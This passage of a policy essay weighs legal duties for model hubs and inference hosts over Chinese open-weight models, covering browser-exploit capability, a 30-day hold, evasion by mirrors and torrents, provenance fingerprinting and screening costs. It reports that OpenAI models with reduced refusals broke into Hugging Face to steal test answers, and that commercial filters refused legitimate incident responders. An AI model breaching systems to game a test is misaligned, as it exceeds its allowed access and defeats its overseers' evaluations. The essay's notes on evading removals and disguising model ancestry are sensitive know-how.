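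The United States might still influence foreign developers through hubs and hosts. MacCarthy proposes making compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the American market, for both open and closed models. Moonshot has a financial reason to accept this condition because it earns a share of what foreign clouds charge for its models, but a hobbyist who uploads an altered copy for free does not.

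A hub can hold a model back, limit who downloads it, or refuse it. It makes these decisions before anyone uses the model, with very little information. A security tester and a thief download the same file, and a thief can invent a plausible employer on an access form.

An inference host can monitor what customers do and cut them off, much as the developer could have before it published the weights. The host can also keep adjusting its filters as new kinds of misuse appear. A customer who spends two days building an attack on Firefox sends many requests through the host's machines, which gives the host a chance to notice.

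Hosts don't seem to use these powers much against hacking. Ament and colleagues built their Firefox attacks through commercial services, and no provider, including Z.ai itself, refused or blocked their requests. They had described the work as a security exercise, but a criminal would do that too. A legal duty could make hosts check more carefully for attacks, but they would struggle to tell attackers from defenders. Hugging Face's staff ran into this problem when American models refused to help them read the logs of a break-in. Hosts could instead ask customers to register before using the strongest hacking models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

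A host loses control of a model once a customer takes a copy of the weights elsewhere. This gap is smaller for the largest models because few people have the hardware to run them. Even GLM-5.3 in its smallest form needs 217 gigabytes.

### A 30-day hold, day by day

Suppose an American law requires hubs to hold back every highly capable new model for 30 days but places no duty on hosts. A Chinese developer uploads a model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 to Hugging Face and publishes it the same day on ModelScope, the Chinese hub.

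- **Day 0:** Hugging Face hides the files. Anyone can download them from ModelScope.
- **Day 2:** An attacker who had prepared in advance could have a working attack based on a newly published browser fix.
- **Day 3:** Hosts that took the weights from ModelScope begin selling access, if they move as fast as they did with K3.
- **Day 7:** Firefox and Chrome, which now update weekly, have each shipped a new version. The first attack stops working on updated browsers, and the attacker starts on the next set of fixes.
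- **Day 22:** Government testers finish their assessment, if they take as long as CAISI took over GLM-5.2.
- **Day 30:** Hugging Face lists the model, limits access to it or refuses it.

The hold would let Hugging Face read a test report before deciding whether to list a model, whereas today it lists a model first and learns about it later. Fewer people would download the model in its first month, because the usual download commands would fail. Some would wait, and others would lose interest.

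The hold does not give defenders the head start they need, because the first attackers to get the weights had them on day 0. Four weekly browser updates go out during the hold, but each opens a new gap that anyone who downloaded the weights from ModelScope can exploit.

Extending the hold to hosts would achieve more, since people without powerful computers could no longer rent the model from an American company on day 3. Making the developer wait a month before publishing the model anywhere would achieve still more, lengthening the lag in hacking ability from six or seven months to seven or eight. The extra month would help only if defenders could work with the model during it, as Z.ai's security partners did, or already had a closed model at least as good.

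### Casual users and determined attackers

A good argument for gatekeeping is that it would hinder the people who gain most from a capable model. An expert hacker can already do much of what GLM-5.3 does, but an unskilled person gains a great deal. Unskilled people are also probably the easiest to deter, because they use whatever is on the best-known site and rent it from the cheapest host. A fair number would give up if they had to search a foreign website, find a working copy and set up the hardware.

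MacCarthy argues that a ban on models that fail safety tests would push them underground and make them unattractive to ordinary users. He compares it with bans on guns and child abuse material. The second comparison is closer, since those images are also files that people can copy endlessly. Removing them from mainstream sites limits casual access, even though it doesn't end the trade. But a single capable criminal can use a banned model to build an attack and then sell the attack to thousands of people who never use the model themselves.

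The case against gatekeeping is that it would stop legitimate users rather than attackers. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says that published weights "are shared globally in minutes", so a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. The Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partners seem to have accepted something similar. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads their June warning as a sign that they no longer think powerful hacking tools can be restricted to well-meaning users. In August, researchers at the company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Hiding a model file on Hugging Face would be unlikely to have stopped them.

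Defenders would lose more than attackers under the 30-day hold because defenders would obey it. Z.ai claims its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers. A large software company that couldn't use such a model for a month could use a closed one instead. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program might have neither the money nor the credentials to do that. Exempting approved security teams from the hold would help, but an approval process is most likely to miss volunteers.

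The evidence on hacking favours critics of relying on a hold at the hub alone. An attack takes two days and downloading the model elsewhere takes minutes, so the hold would mostly affect people who posed little threat. Duties on hosts are more promising because they reach people who have found the weights but can't run them themselves. The number of users matters less for biological weapons, since one determined group could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and such a group would surely try a second website.

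## How easily could such duties be evaded?

China began blocking Hugging Face in 2023, but Chinese engineers kept using its models. A free service called HF-Mirror passes the files on, and users reach it by changing one setting in the standard download software. Others use ModelScope, or a VPN, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. Getting a model from somewhere other than its usual hub therefore takes very little effort. But Beijing probably tolerates these workarounds because its AI industry needs the models, so the block doesn't show what a determined government could achieve.

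### Routes around a hub

If American law made Hugging Face remove a Chinese model, many users would download it from a foreign hub, where the developer has often already uploaded it. The foreign hub breaks no law of its own country by hosting the model. An American regulator could order internet providers to block the site, as India did with TikTok, but users could get around the block with a VPN.

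People can share model files without a hub. In a torrent, each person who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a torrent of them on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted copies, but the files kept circulating.

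Someone can also upload a removed model to the same hub again under another name. The hub can catch exact copies with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, because identical files produce identical hashes. But changing a single weight or compressing the model changes the hash, and the hub then has to compare the models themselves.

Unofficial copies are riskier to use because they may not have been scanned for malicious code. Delisting a model could therefore leave some harmless users less protected.

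Companies can evade a ban too, but they have more to lose. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggests that a firm could run a banned model through a subsidiary, though cloud providers' customer checks and the reach of US export law beyond its borders would make this harder. A firm could also run a saved copy in a data centre with no internet connection, where regulators would struggle to detect it. But it would be risking its federal contracts to save money on tokens, and any unhappy employee could report it, so most large firms would surely prefer a model that is formally legal.

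### Nvidia's version of a Chinese model

According to Qianlong's *视频* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue, later said that the GLM 5.2 his staff used to investigate the July break-in was a derivative that Nvidia redistributes, not the original Chinese release. Quartz also reports that the model was an Nvidia version of a Chinese one. Nvidia publishes compressed versions of many popular models to suit its own chips, and this may well have been one of them.

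Whether that file counts as foreign depends on the rule. It counts as American if the rule goes by the publisher's address, but as Chinese under the Senate's defence bill. Under the EU's AI Act, Zhipu would normally remain the provider.

Delangue concluded that a model of Chinese origin is completely safe to use in the United States, since anyone can adapt it and host it themselves. Self-hosting does keep prompts safe, but compression would not reliably remove a backdoor or political slant, and an American company's name on the page doesn't mean that the company looked for either. Delangue also has an interest in this conclusion, as his company distributes these models and Nvidia is buying the company.

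### Tracing a model's origin

The easiest way to learn a model's origin is to read its page. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from and draws family trees from their answers. This works well when uploaders are honest and careful, but *TokenPrint* (2026) points out that model cards may omit the base model.

One such omission came to light in 2024. A small American team that included Stanford students released Llama3-V, which could answer questions about pictures. Other developers noticed that it closely matched a model from Tsinghua University and the Beijing company ModelBest. Llama3-V could even read writing on ancient bamboo strips, a skill that the Chinese team had taught its own model from unpublished scans. The Americans apologised and withdrew Llama3-V. (The Chinese model was itself built on Meta's Llama 3, so its ancestry ran from America to China and back.)

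Investigators who have the weights of both a suspected derivative and its suspected parent can compare them directly. Training starts from random numbers, so the weights of two independently trained models match no better than chance. Further training usually moves each weight only slightly, so a derivative still closely resembles its parent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair.

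Someone can hide a model's resemblance to its parent from a simple comparison of weights by rearranging the model's internal units. If the connections move with the units, the model gives exactly the same answers, but its weights no longer line up with the parent's. Zhu and colleagues also built a test that first works out which units correspond. It still worked after such rearrangements, and even after individual layers were retrained from scratch. Comparing weights is therefore hard to fool, but it requires access to the weights, which a company that sells only a finished service doesn't publish.

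Behavioural fingerprints can indicate whether one model was derived from another, without access to the weights. An investigator asks both models the same questions and measures whether their answers are more alike than those of unrelated models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) applies this method to more than 600 models. The method found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were derived.

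Those results are good for research but would be a problem for law enforcement. A method that missed 10% to 20% of the more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives in Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) would overlook at least 10,000 models, and it would also flag some models unrelated to Qwen. The largest models Nikolić and colleagues tested had only 4 billion weights, and the derivatives were ordinary ones that nobody had tried to disguise.

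Newer fingerprinting methods are meant to withstand more changes. *Stemma* (2026) explains that fine-tuning, merging, compression and distillation can all alter a model's answers, as can the host's prompts and settings, so older fingerprints that depend on particular answers may fail. *Stemma* reports that its method separates related from unrelated models better than earlier methods across many such changes.

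*TokenPrint* instead compares models' internal layers. It asks each model the same 250 questions and lists the words that the model's later layers favour. It then divides the number of words two lists share by the number of distinct words across both. Two lists of ten words with six in common would score 6/14, or about 0.43. The scores follow known family relationships even between models with different designs, but *TokenPrint* does not treat them as proof of exact ancestry, because nominally independent models may have learned from much of the same text.

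A developer could also plant an identifying signal, or watermark, in a model. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this requires altering the model during training. An American hub would therefore need the Chinese developer's help, and watermarking would come too late for a model already released.

### What "substantially" derived means

The Senate's defence bill would restrict models that come "substantially" from a restricted one, including through distillation. "Substantially" is a matter of degree, but researchers usually ask a narrower question. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) counts a model as either derived from another, if it was made by further training or compressing that model, or unrelated, if it was trained independently from scratch.

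For example, DeepSeek made some models by training Meta's Llama on answers from its own R1. Comparing weights would correctly identify Llama as the parent but would find no trace of R1. The bill would still cover these models if their "training outputs" came substantially from R1. Comparing answers might reveal R1's influence, but not how much of the training data came from R1.

Merging raises a similar problem. Suppose an engineer averages the weights of a restricted model and another model, giving the restricted one a 20% share. Investigators with the weights of both originals and the merged model could probably work out that share, but they couldn't tell from the word "substantially" whether 20% is enough.

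| How someone made the new model | Comparing weights | Comparing answers | Does it come "substantially" from the old one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing the old model | Shows the link | Usually shows the link | Almost certainly |
| Training it further | Shows the link | Usually shows the link, less clearly after heavy training | Probably |
| Merging it with another model | Usually shows both parents | May point to either parent | Depends on the share |
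| Training a different model on its answers | Doesn't show the link | May show a resemblance | Unclear |

A regulator could demand an American company's weights and training records and punish false statements, so it would not have to rely on fingerprints alone. These powers would make distillation by a known company manageable, at least if the company kept good records of where its training data came from, but they would not help with an anonymous uploader.

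### The hardware a large model needs

Copying a very large model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits (half a byte) each. The published files are slightly larger, presumably because some weights are stored more precisely. They fit on a 2-terabyte drive, and downloading them over a fast connection of one gigabit per second takes about three hours.

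To answer at a useful speed, the computer has to keep the weights in the fast memory of its AI processors. A common type has 80 gigabytes, so K3's 1,400 gigabytes of weights require at least 18 processors. In practice K3 needs more, because the processors also need working memory for each conversation. These processors usually come in servers of eight, so the buyer would need three servers. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, puts the cost of the hardware for running the most capable open models at full capacity at up to millions of dollars.

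A patient user could leave the weights on the drive and read them as needed. A good drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so reading all of K3's weights would take 200 seconds per token. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. Even if K3 used just a fiftieth, a 500-token answer would take more than half an hour.

| Model | Memory for the weights | 80-gigabyte processors needed, at minimum |
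|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, at 4 bits | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| GLM-5.3, in its smallest form | 217 GB | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 1, or a laptop with 32 GB of memory |

Tom's Hardware considers self-hosting most economical for organisations with heavy, steady use. A duty on paid hosts would therefore mainly affect customers who want a model like K3 but use it too little to justify buying the hardware.

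Customers can get around such a duty by renting bare processors and running the model themselves. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for each processor, three servers with 24 processors in total would cost $72 an hour, or about $1,700 a day. An ordinary customer would find that price absurd, because $72 buys about 16 million tokens from a host at GLM-5.2's list price. A criminal gang might pay it, since an attack on Firefox took up to two days and $1,000 of computing to develop. The company renting out the processors can ask who the customer is, but it normally can't see which model the customer is running. A duty that covered only sales of a model's answers would not apply to these rentals at all.

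Customers could also buy from a host abroad. Tom's Hardware says that an individual or small company could get around a block on DeepSeek's website with a VPN, although limits on payments and app downloads would still work fairly well. Some customers would be worse off, since switching from Fireworks to Moonshot's own service would send their prompts to a Chinese company.

### After earlier removals and blocks

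Past removals suggest that popular models usually remain available elsewhere, though there are few good measurements of how many people go on to get them there. When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan in 2022, copies spread by torrent. The installation guide for text-generation-webui, a popular program for running models at home, included links to those copies.

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it about a day later because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. People who had already downloaded it put copies back on Hugging Face. The licence allowed this, so the withdrawal had almost no effect on anyone who wanted the model.

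Civitai's ban had a larger effect. Its users moved only about one model to Hugging Face for every seven deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted. The two counts don't cover exactly the same models, and people presumably moved their favourites first, so the share of actual use that survived was probably higher than one in seven. Even so, many of the less popular models may have become much harder to find.

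The best measurement concerns a chatbot rather than a downloadable model. After Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, OpenAI cut off Italian users for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around blocks rose. Some programmers may have recovered by going back to working without ChatGPT rather than by evading the block.

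None of these users faced much risk of punishment. A law with heavy fines for businesses would probably achieve more, since such a law led Apple and Google to remove TikTok from their app stores, but it would do little about saved copies. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, notes that nobody has complete data on where open models are in use. The number of saved copies is likely to grow, since security teams now have a reason to keep an open model ready. Boudier (2026), in *Be Ready Before the Attack*, advises them to set up their own before they need it.

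### If Beijing stops the releases

Evasion would matter much less for future models if Chinese companies stopped publishing the weights. In July 2026, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

Webster has no doubt that Beijing can stop releases such as DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, and he infers that it did not consider their risks unacceptable. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change that judgment, but fear of dissidents probably won't, because the state already watches the internet closely and few dissidents could afford the hardware to run the models.

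On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The main terms appear in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026):

- The controls would cover putting a model that contains restricted technology on computers abroad.
- They would not cover foreign customers' use of a model through an API, a website or an app.
- Open-source exports would get a simplified licence.
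- Technology that is already public would be exempt.

Some exporters had to start registering transfers the same day, before the rules were final. The public could comment until 15 November.

Most open models could probably still be released under these rules. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the outright prohibitions include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. The limits on hacking technology could be a bigger obstacle. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the draft would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding security flaws. A strong general model can do both, so the effect on a successor to GLM-5.3 would depend on how officials interpret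 those terms.

Early signs point to supervision rather than a ban. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply, but is not doing so.

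DeepSeek has also set its own limits. Under a policy of 3 December, approving a model for online service no longer covers releasing its weights, which needs a separate decision. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This comparison is close to a test of marginal risk.

If Beijing tightened the rules, foreign businesses could keep the weights they had already saved, but they might get newer models only through services that the Chinese developers run. The Berlin regulator objected to that arrangement.

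## What would such duties cost open research and competition?

Researchers and ordinary businesses are the people most likely to obey a gatekeeping duty, so they would bear much of the burden. How much they lost would depend mainly on how heavily they rely on foreign models and how often hubs blocked models they should have allowed.

### How far research and business rely on Chinese models

Researchers who study how models learn or fail usually need the weights, because they want to change them or look inside. Counting derivative models measures this reliance better than counting citations, since a paper that only compares its own model with Qwen also cites Qwen. 虎嗅网's *从1%到69%，美国AI对中国开源模型的依赖有多深？* (2026) gives figures from the ATOM project, which campaigns for American open models. Qwen's share of new fine-tuned models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Each model counts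 equally in this share, whether it is a student's weekend project or a commercial product.

Relying on one family of models can also mislead researchers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models on mathematics by rewarding their answers. With random rewards, a Qwen model still improved by about 21 percentage points on a standard test, compared with 29 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards did little for Meta's Llama or for OLMo, an American open model. Some published findings about this kind of training may therefore be specific to Qwen, and nobody could check them without access to Qwen.

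Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, commissioned a survey of 400 American corporate decision-makers in September 2026. In the survey, Chinese models took 89% of US companies' spending on open models, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Kimi alone took 61%, and Llama, the leading Western model, took 7%.

That is a very large share of a fairly small market. Menlo puts open-model use at about 2,900 trillion tokens a month and the average price at $0.13 per million, which comes to roughly $4.5 billion a year. By comparison, it expects businesses to spend $122.7 billion on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in 2026. But spending understates how much open models are used, since the average closed-model token costs more than five times as much.

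Some companies depend on the lower cost of open-weight models. The gross margin of Harvey, an American legal AI company, had fallen to about minus 50% by June, so it was spending around $150 to provide its service for every $100 it earned. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on Kimi K3.

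Many companies use both closed and open models. In a survey by AI Engineer (2026), 94% of respondents used closed models and 45% used open ones, so at least 39% used both. DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and give routine analysis to cheaper Chinese models, according to Fortune (2026). SlashData found that a higher share, 79% of developers who were adding AI to their applications, used open models, but many of them never ran one in a finished product.

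The mix of open and closed models in use is also changing quickly. On a model router run by the software company Vercel, open models' share of tokens rose from about 11% in April to 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). These figures include open models from every country, and Vercel's customers are probably more eager than most to try new models.

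The estimate that nearly 80% of US startups build on Chinese models, cited in a letter to the commerce secretary published by Senator Cotton's office, should be treated with caution. Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models* attributes the number to partners at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. One of them, Martin Casado, has explained that he meant 80% of the startups that use open models, and those startups were a minority of the total.

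### The July break-in at Hugging Face

Supporters of open models often cite Hugging Face's experience. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by an AI agent that began with a malicious dataset. Loading the dataset ran the attacker's code on one of the company's machines. The agent then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend.

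When the safety filters on commercial models blocked the attack logs, the staff turned to GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials had to leave the company's systems. (The disclosure names the copy of GLM-5.2 in Zhipu's own account, although Delangue later said it was Nvidia's version. It does not name the providers that refused, or their countries.)

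OpenAI (2026) explained five days later that it had reduced its models' refusals for a test of hacking ability, and that the models had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers. The attackers were therefore closed models, though criminals could not have bought them in that form.

The case shows that safety filters can block a legitimate defender during an emergency. It also shows how the 30-day hold on new models could do harm, because GLM-5.2 came out in June and might still have been unavailable in mid-July under that hold.

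Hugging Face's experience doesn't prove that defenders need Chinese models in particular, or that closed models are unsuitable for this work. Hugging Face does not mention trying an American open model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, so we can't tell whether one would have done the job as well. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme for vetted security teams. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the closed models were capable enough, but the provider couldn't check who was asking. OpenMined is promoting its own method for such checks, but its diagnosis fits Hugging Face's account. Vetting would help a well-known company more than a volunteer who discovers a break-in at the weekend.

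Nobody can tell from one incident how often this happens. Defenders like to publicise their successes, but criminals who get good results from GLM-5.2 keep quiet. Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Screening two million models

A duty to check every upload would affect far more people than a ban on a few famous models. Suppose a hub holds 2 million models, 1 in 10,000 of them harmful, and has a test that catches 95% of the harmful models and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and the test is probably better than any that exists.

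| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful models | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless models | 39,996 | 1,959,804 | 1,999,800 |
| All models | 40,186 | 1,959,814 | 2,000,000 |

Only about one in 210 flagged models is harmful, because harmless models are so common that the 2% flagged by mistake far outnumber the harmful ones. For half of all flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,000 harmless models.

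The hub could have staff review every flagged model. At half an hour each, that would take about 20,000 hours, or 11 people working full time for a year. Nvidia could easily afford this once it owns Hugging Face, but a hub run by a university or volunteers could not. The cheap alternative is to remove whatever the test flags and wait for complaints.

Mistaken flags would be hardest on small uploaders. If the test wrongly flagged a Qwen model, Alibaba would have lawyers and probably a contact at the hub, and the hub would be without a popular model until it fixed the mistake. A student whose model was removed the week before a conference deadline could only appeal through a web form. Many hobbyists would probably give up, and losing their models would hardly affect the hub.

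Mistakes would be more common in some subjects than in others. A test for hacking ability would tend to flag tools that security teams use on their own systems. Even a perfect test for backdoors would flag the roughly 800 models in which Hughes and colleagues planted backdoors to study them. The hub would count those flags as correct, but they would still hinder safety research.

A second test of the same quality, applied only to the flagged models, would cut the false alarms to about 800 and still catch about 180 harmful models. This assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because an unusual model could easily cause errors in both.

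Screening would be more manageable if it covered only the 2,875 models that account for about half of Hugging Face's downloads. It would produce about 57 false alarms, which one person could review in a week. But it would miss most harmful uploads unless they became popular.

The result also depends on what counts as harmful. If a regulator included every model with its safeguards removed, the rate would be about 1 in 450, judging by the roughly 6,500 models tagged that way in July. About one flag in eleven would then be correct. The hub could find those models by searching for the tags, at least until uploaders learned to leave them off.

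### Wrongful removals under copyright law

Hosts have the longest experience of removing material over other people's objections in copyright. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample drawn from more than 108 million removal requests, nearly all of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4% of the requests in the sample targeted material that plainly wasn't the copyrighted work at issue, and nearly 30% were of questionable validity.

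Those error rates worry many copyright scholars, but they are far lower than in the screening example, where more than 99% of the flags are wrong. The sender of a copyright notice looks for copies of a particular song or film, but a hub looking for dangerous models has nothing as specific to compare them with.

Human review doesn't help much if reviewers have no reason to resist bogus complaints. In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom put a text from 1871, long out of copyright, on the services of ten internet providers. It then complained to each provider in the name of an invented copyright holder, and seven took the text down. Hosts have an incentive to comply even with doubtful complaints, because ignoring a valid one risks a lawsuit and obeying a bogus one usually risks only annoying a customer. Making hubs liable for harmful models would give them the same incentive.

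Appeals catch some mistakes. YouTube reported about 722 million automated copyright claims for the first half of 2021, most of which diverted a video's advertising income rather than removing the video. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million and won 60% of those disputes. YouTube's system therefore produced at least 2.2 million wrong claims in six months, even though it has far more money behind it than any model hub has. The low dispute rate may mean that most of the other claims were correct, or that many uploaders didn't bother to object.

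### Who could afford to comply

Testing a large model thoroughly for insecure code and searching it for single-token backdoors would together cost up to about $2,900, at the prices estimated earlier. Moonshot could easily pay that, but a doctoral student who uploads 20 versions of a model would owe up to about $58,000. If the hub paid for all 2 million models instead, it would owe up to about $5.8 billion, nearly half of what Nvidia agreed to pay for the whole of Hugging Face. Most uploads are small models that cost much less to test, but even at a hundredth of that price, the total would be $58 million.

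The essay on dri.es warns that rules only the largest labs can satisfy could protect them from competition without making anyone safer. European privacy law provides evidence for this. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites before and after the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained relative share. The overall effect faded by the end of the year but persisted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

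Cloud customers might well react the same way to liability for models. A bank's lawyers would prefer a promise to cover losses from Microsoft to one from a 50-person inference host. Large clouds could also spread the cost of testing K3 over thousands of customers. Yet Microsoft, Amazon and Google have publicly opposed premature restrictions on open models, presumably because they earn more from selling access to these models than they would if smaller hosts struggled.

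### The letters of July 2026

Reports that the White House might ban Chinese models prompted two letters within three days. The first, on 22 July, came from the Little Tech Association, a new group of nearly 200 startups whose signatories included the startup investor Y Combinator. One member, the founder Suhail Doshi, predicted that a ban would mean "hundreds of companies that instantly die", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

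Harvey's accounts make that fear understandable, but "instantly" is probably too strong. Weights a company has already saved would keep working unless the law also banned their use, and DoorDash told Congress it could replace most of its Chinese models almost at once. Many startups would still have to pay several times as much per token, and those with thin margins might not survive.

The startups accepted some duties. They asked for continued access to open models with "proportionate safeguards", a phrase that Just Security attributes to the larger letter that followed. According to the Chinese translation in 新浪网's *近200家美国公司跪求特朗普* (2026), they suggested customer verification, logging and rate limits for the most capable hosted models, all of which an inference host can provide. They also wanted every control to have a stated aim, a way of measuring its results and a review date. The same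 letter cites a survey in which nearly half of Y Combinator founders' companies ran most of their production work on open models, usually through American hosts or on their own hardware. A duty on hosts would therefore burden these companies, but their association still considered it acceptable.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and others published the second letter on 24 July, and by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out that none of the original signers sold access to a closed frontier model, and that the text does not mention China. The signers admit in the letter, which appears in full in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because nobody can control a model after release. They ask for more computing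 power for startups and researchers, and oppose "premature restrictions". Many of the signers host models, sell chips or build on free weights, so they were defending their own businesses as well as a principle.

OpenAI and Google signed the letter, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not. The two companies' signatures are weak evidence against David Sacks's charge that the closed labs want their open rivals eliminated, because a company could sign a letter that never mentions China and still lobby against Chinese models. Fortune (2026) also questioned whether the big AI companies' support was genuine. The evidence for the charge is also thin, since it rests largely on a single anonymous source who spoke to Axios.

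Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on the company's website on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using open models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also accepted that a ban would protect US AI companies from competition. He supported tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

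Just Security supports the tests but interprets the distillation policy as an indirect way of removing Anthropic's main open competitors. Outsiders cannot determine Anthropic's motives, but the policy's likely effects are easier to judge. If a government blocked Kimi K3 because of alleged distillation, much of K3's business would go to closed labs, regardless of who proposed the rule or why.

Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. This would address much of the worry about small uploaders, because a hub would need test results for perhaps a few dozen models a year rather than 2 million. The exemption wouldn't help a company like Harvey, which is small but builds on one of the most capable open models. If Moonshot refused to submit K3's successor for testing, Harvey would lose access to it through no fault of its own.

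He also disputed the signers' claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop. The evidence on hacking is mixed. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in, but its successor turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks.

### Whether Chinese models crowd out American ones

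Restrictions might also help competition, if cheap Chinese models are driving American open developers out of business. A company that gives its weights away has to earn money from hosting, support or licences, which is difficult when a better model costs $0.13 per million tokens. Llama's 7% share of spending is consistent with this.

But American open developers have had other problems. Gradient Flow blames restrictive licences and small model sizes. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the nonprofit that makes OLMo, lost three leaders to Microsoft in March 2026, and its main funder is moving towards applied AI, according to Heavybit's *The Base Layer Will Be Open*. Neither setback is obviously related to Kimi's price. Some American companies are still willing to compete. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that a major US lab returned to publishing weights over the summer.

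Senator Cotton's letter describes a different kind of displacement, in which customers leave proprietary American models for "good enough" Chinese ones. If those customers lost access to the Chinese models, many would presumably return to the proprietary ones. Axios describes powerful American open alternatives as limited, so in the short run OpenAI and Anthropic would probably gain more than Ai2. Over several years, investors might fund better American open models if the market were protected, though nobody has shown that they would.

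A rule based on Chinese origin would at least spare American open developers the cost of complying, but one that made hubs responsible for every open model would burden those developers too. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that domestic rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones and leave leadership in open models to other countries. Ai2 would have to meet the same demands as Alibaba with far less money and no cloud business to cover its legal costs.

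## Which marketplace duties could be carried over to models, and in what form?

The judges in Amazon's dog-collar case gave four reasons for holding a marketplace responsible: it was the only party left to sue, liability would encourage safety, it could keep defective goods out of circulation, and it could spread the cost of injuries. A marketplace duty makes sense for models only where those reasons apply. They apply fairly well to companies that sell access to a model, but rather poorly to a hub that gives model files away.

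### The four reasons applied to models

Amazon lost partly because it had let vendors such as The Furry Gang hide. Alibaba and Moonshot use their own names on Hugging Face, but collecting money from a company in China is difficult. An account like Audnai, which uploaded the altered GLM models, is much more like The Furry Gang. Plaintiffs can also often sue somebody else, such as the company that built the model into a product.

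Whether liability would encourage safety depends on the intermediary's influence over the developer. Pennsylvania's courts excused an auction house from liability for a tractor it sold partly because, as the Third Circuit explained, it had no continuing, profitable relationship with the tractor's maker. A cloud provider that pays Moonshot a share of its revenue does have such a relationship. Hugging Face earns nothing directly from a free upload, and its main source of influence over the developer is the listing itself.

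All three kinds of company can stop offering a model once they know of a fault, though a hub can stop only new downloads. When nobody has reported a fault, a hub may know less about the model than a bank that has tested it for months.

A company that charges for use can easily spread the cost of claims among its customers. A host with $100 million in annual sales could cover $1 million of claims by raising its prices 1%. A hub can't raise the price of a free download, so its paying subscribers would pay for injuries caused by files they never used.

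### Warehouses, listings and restaurants

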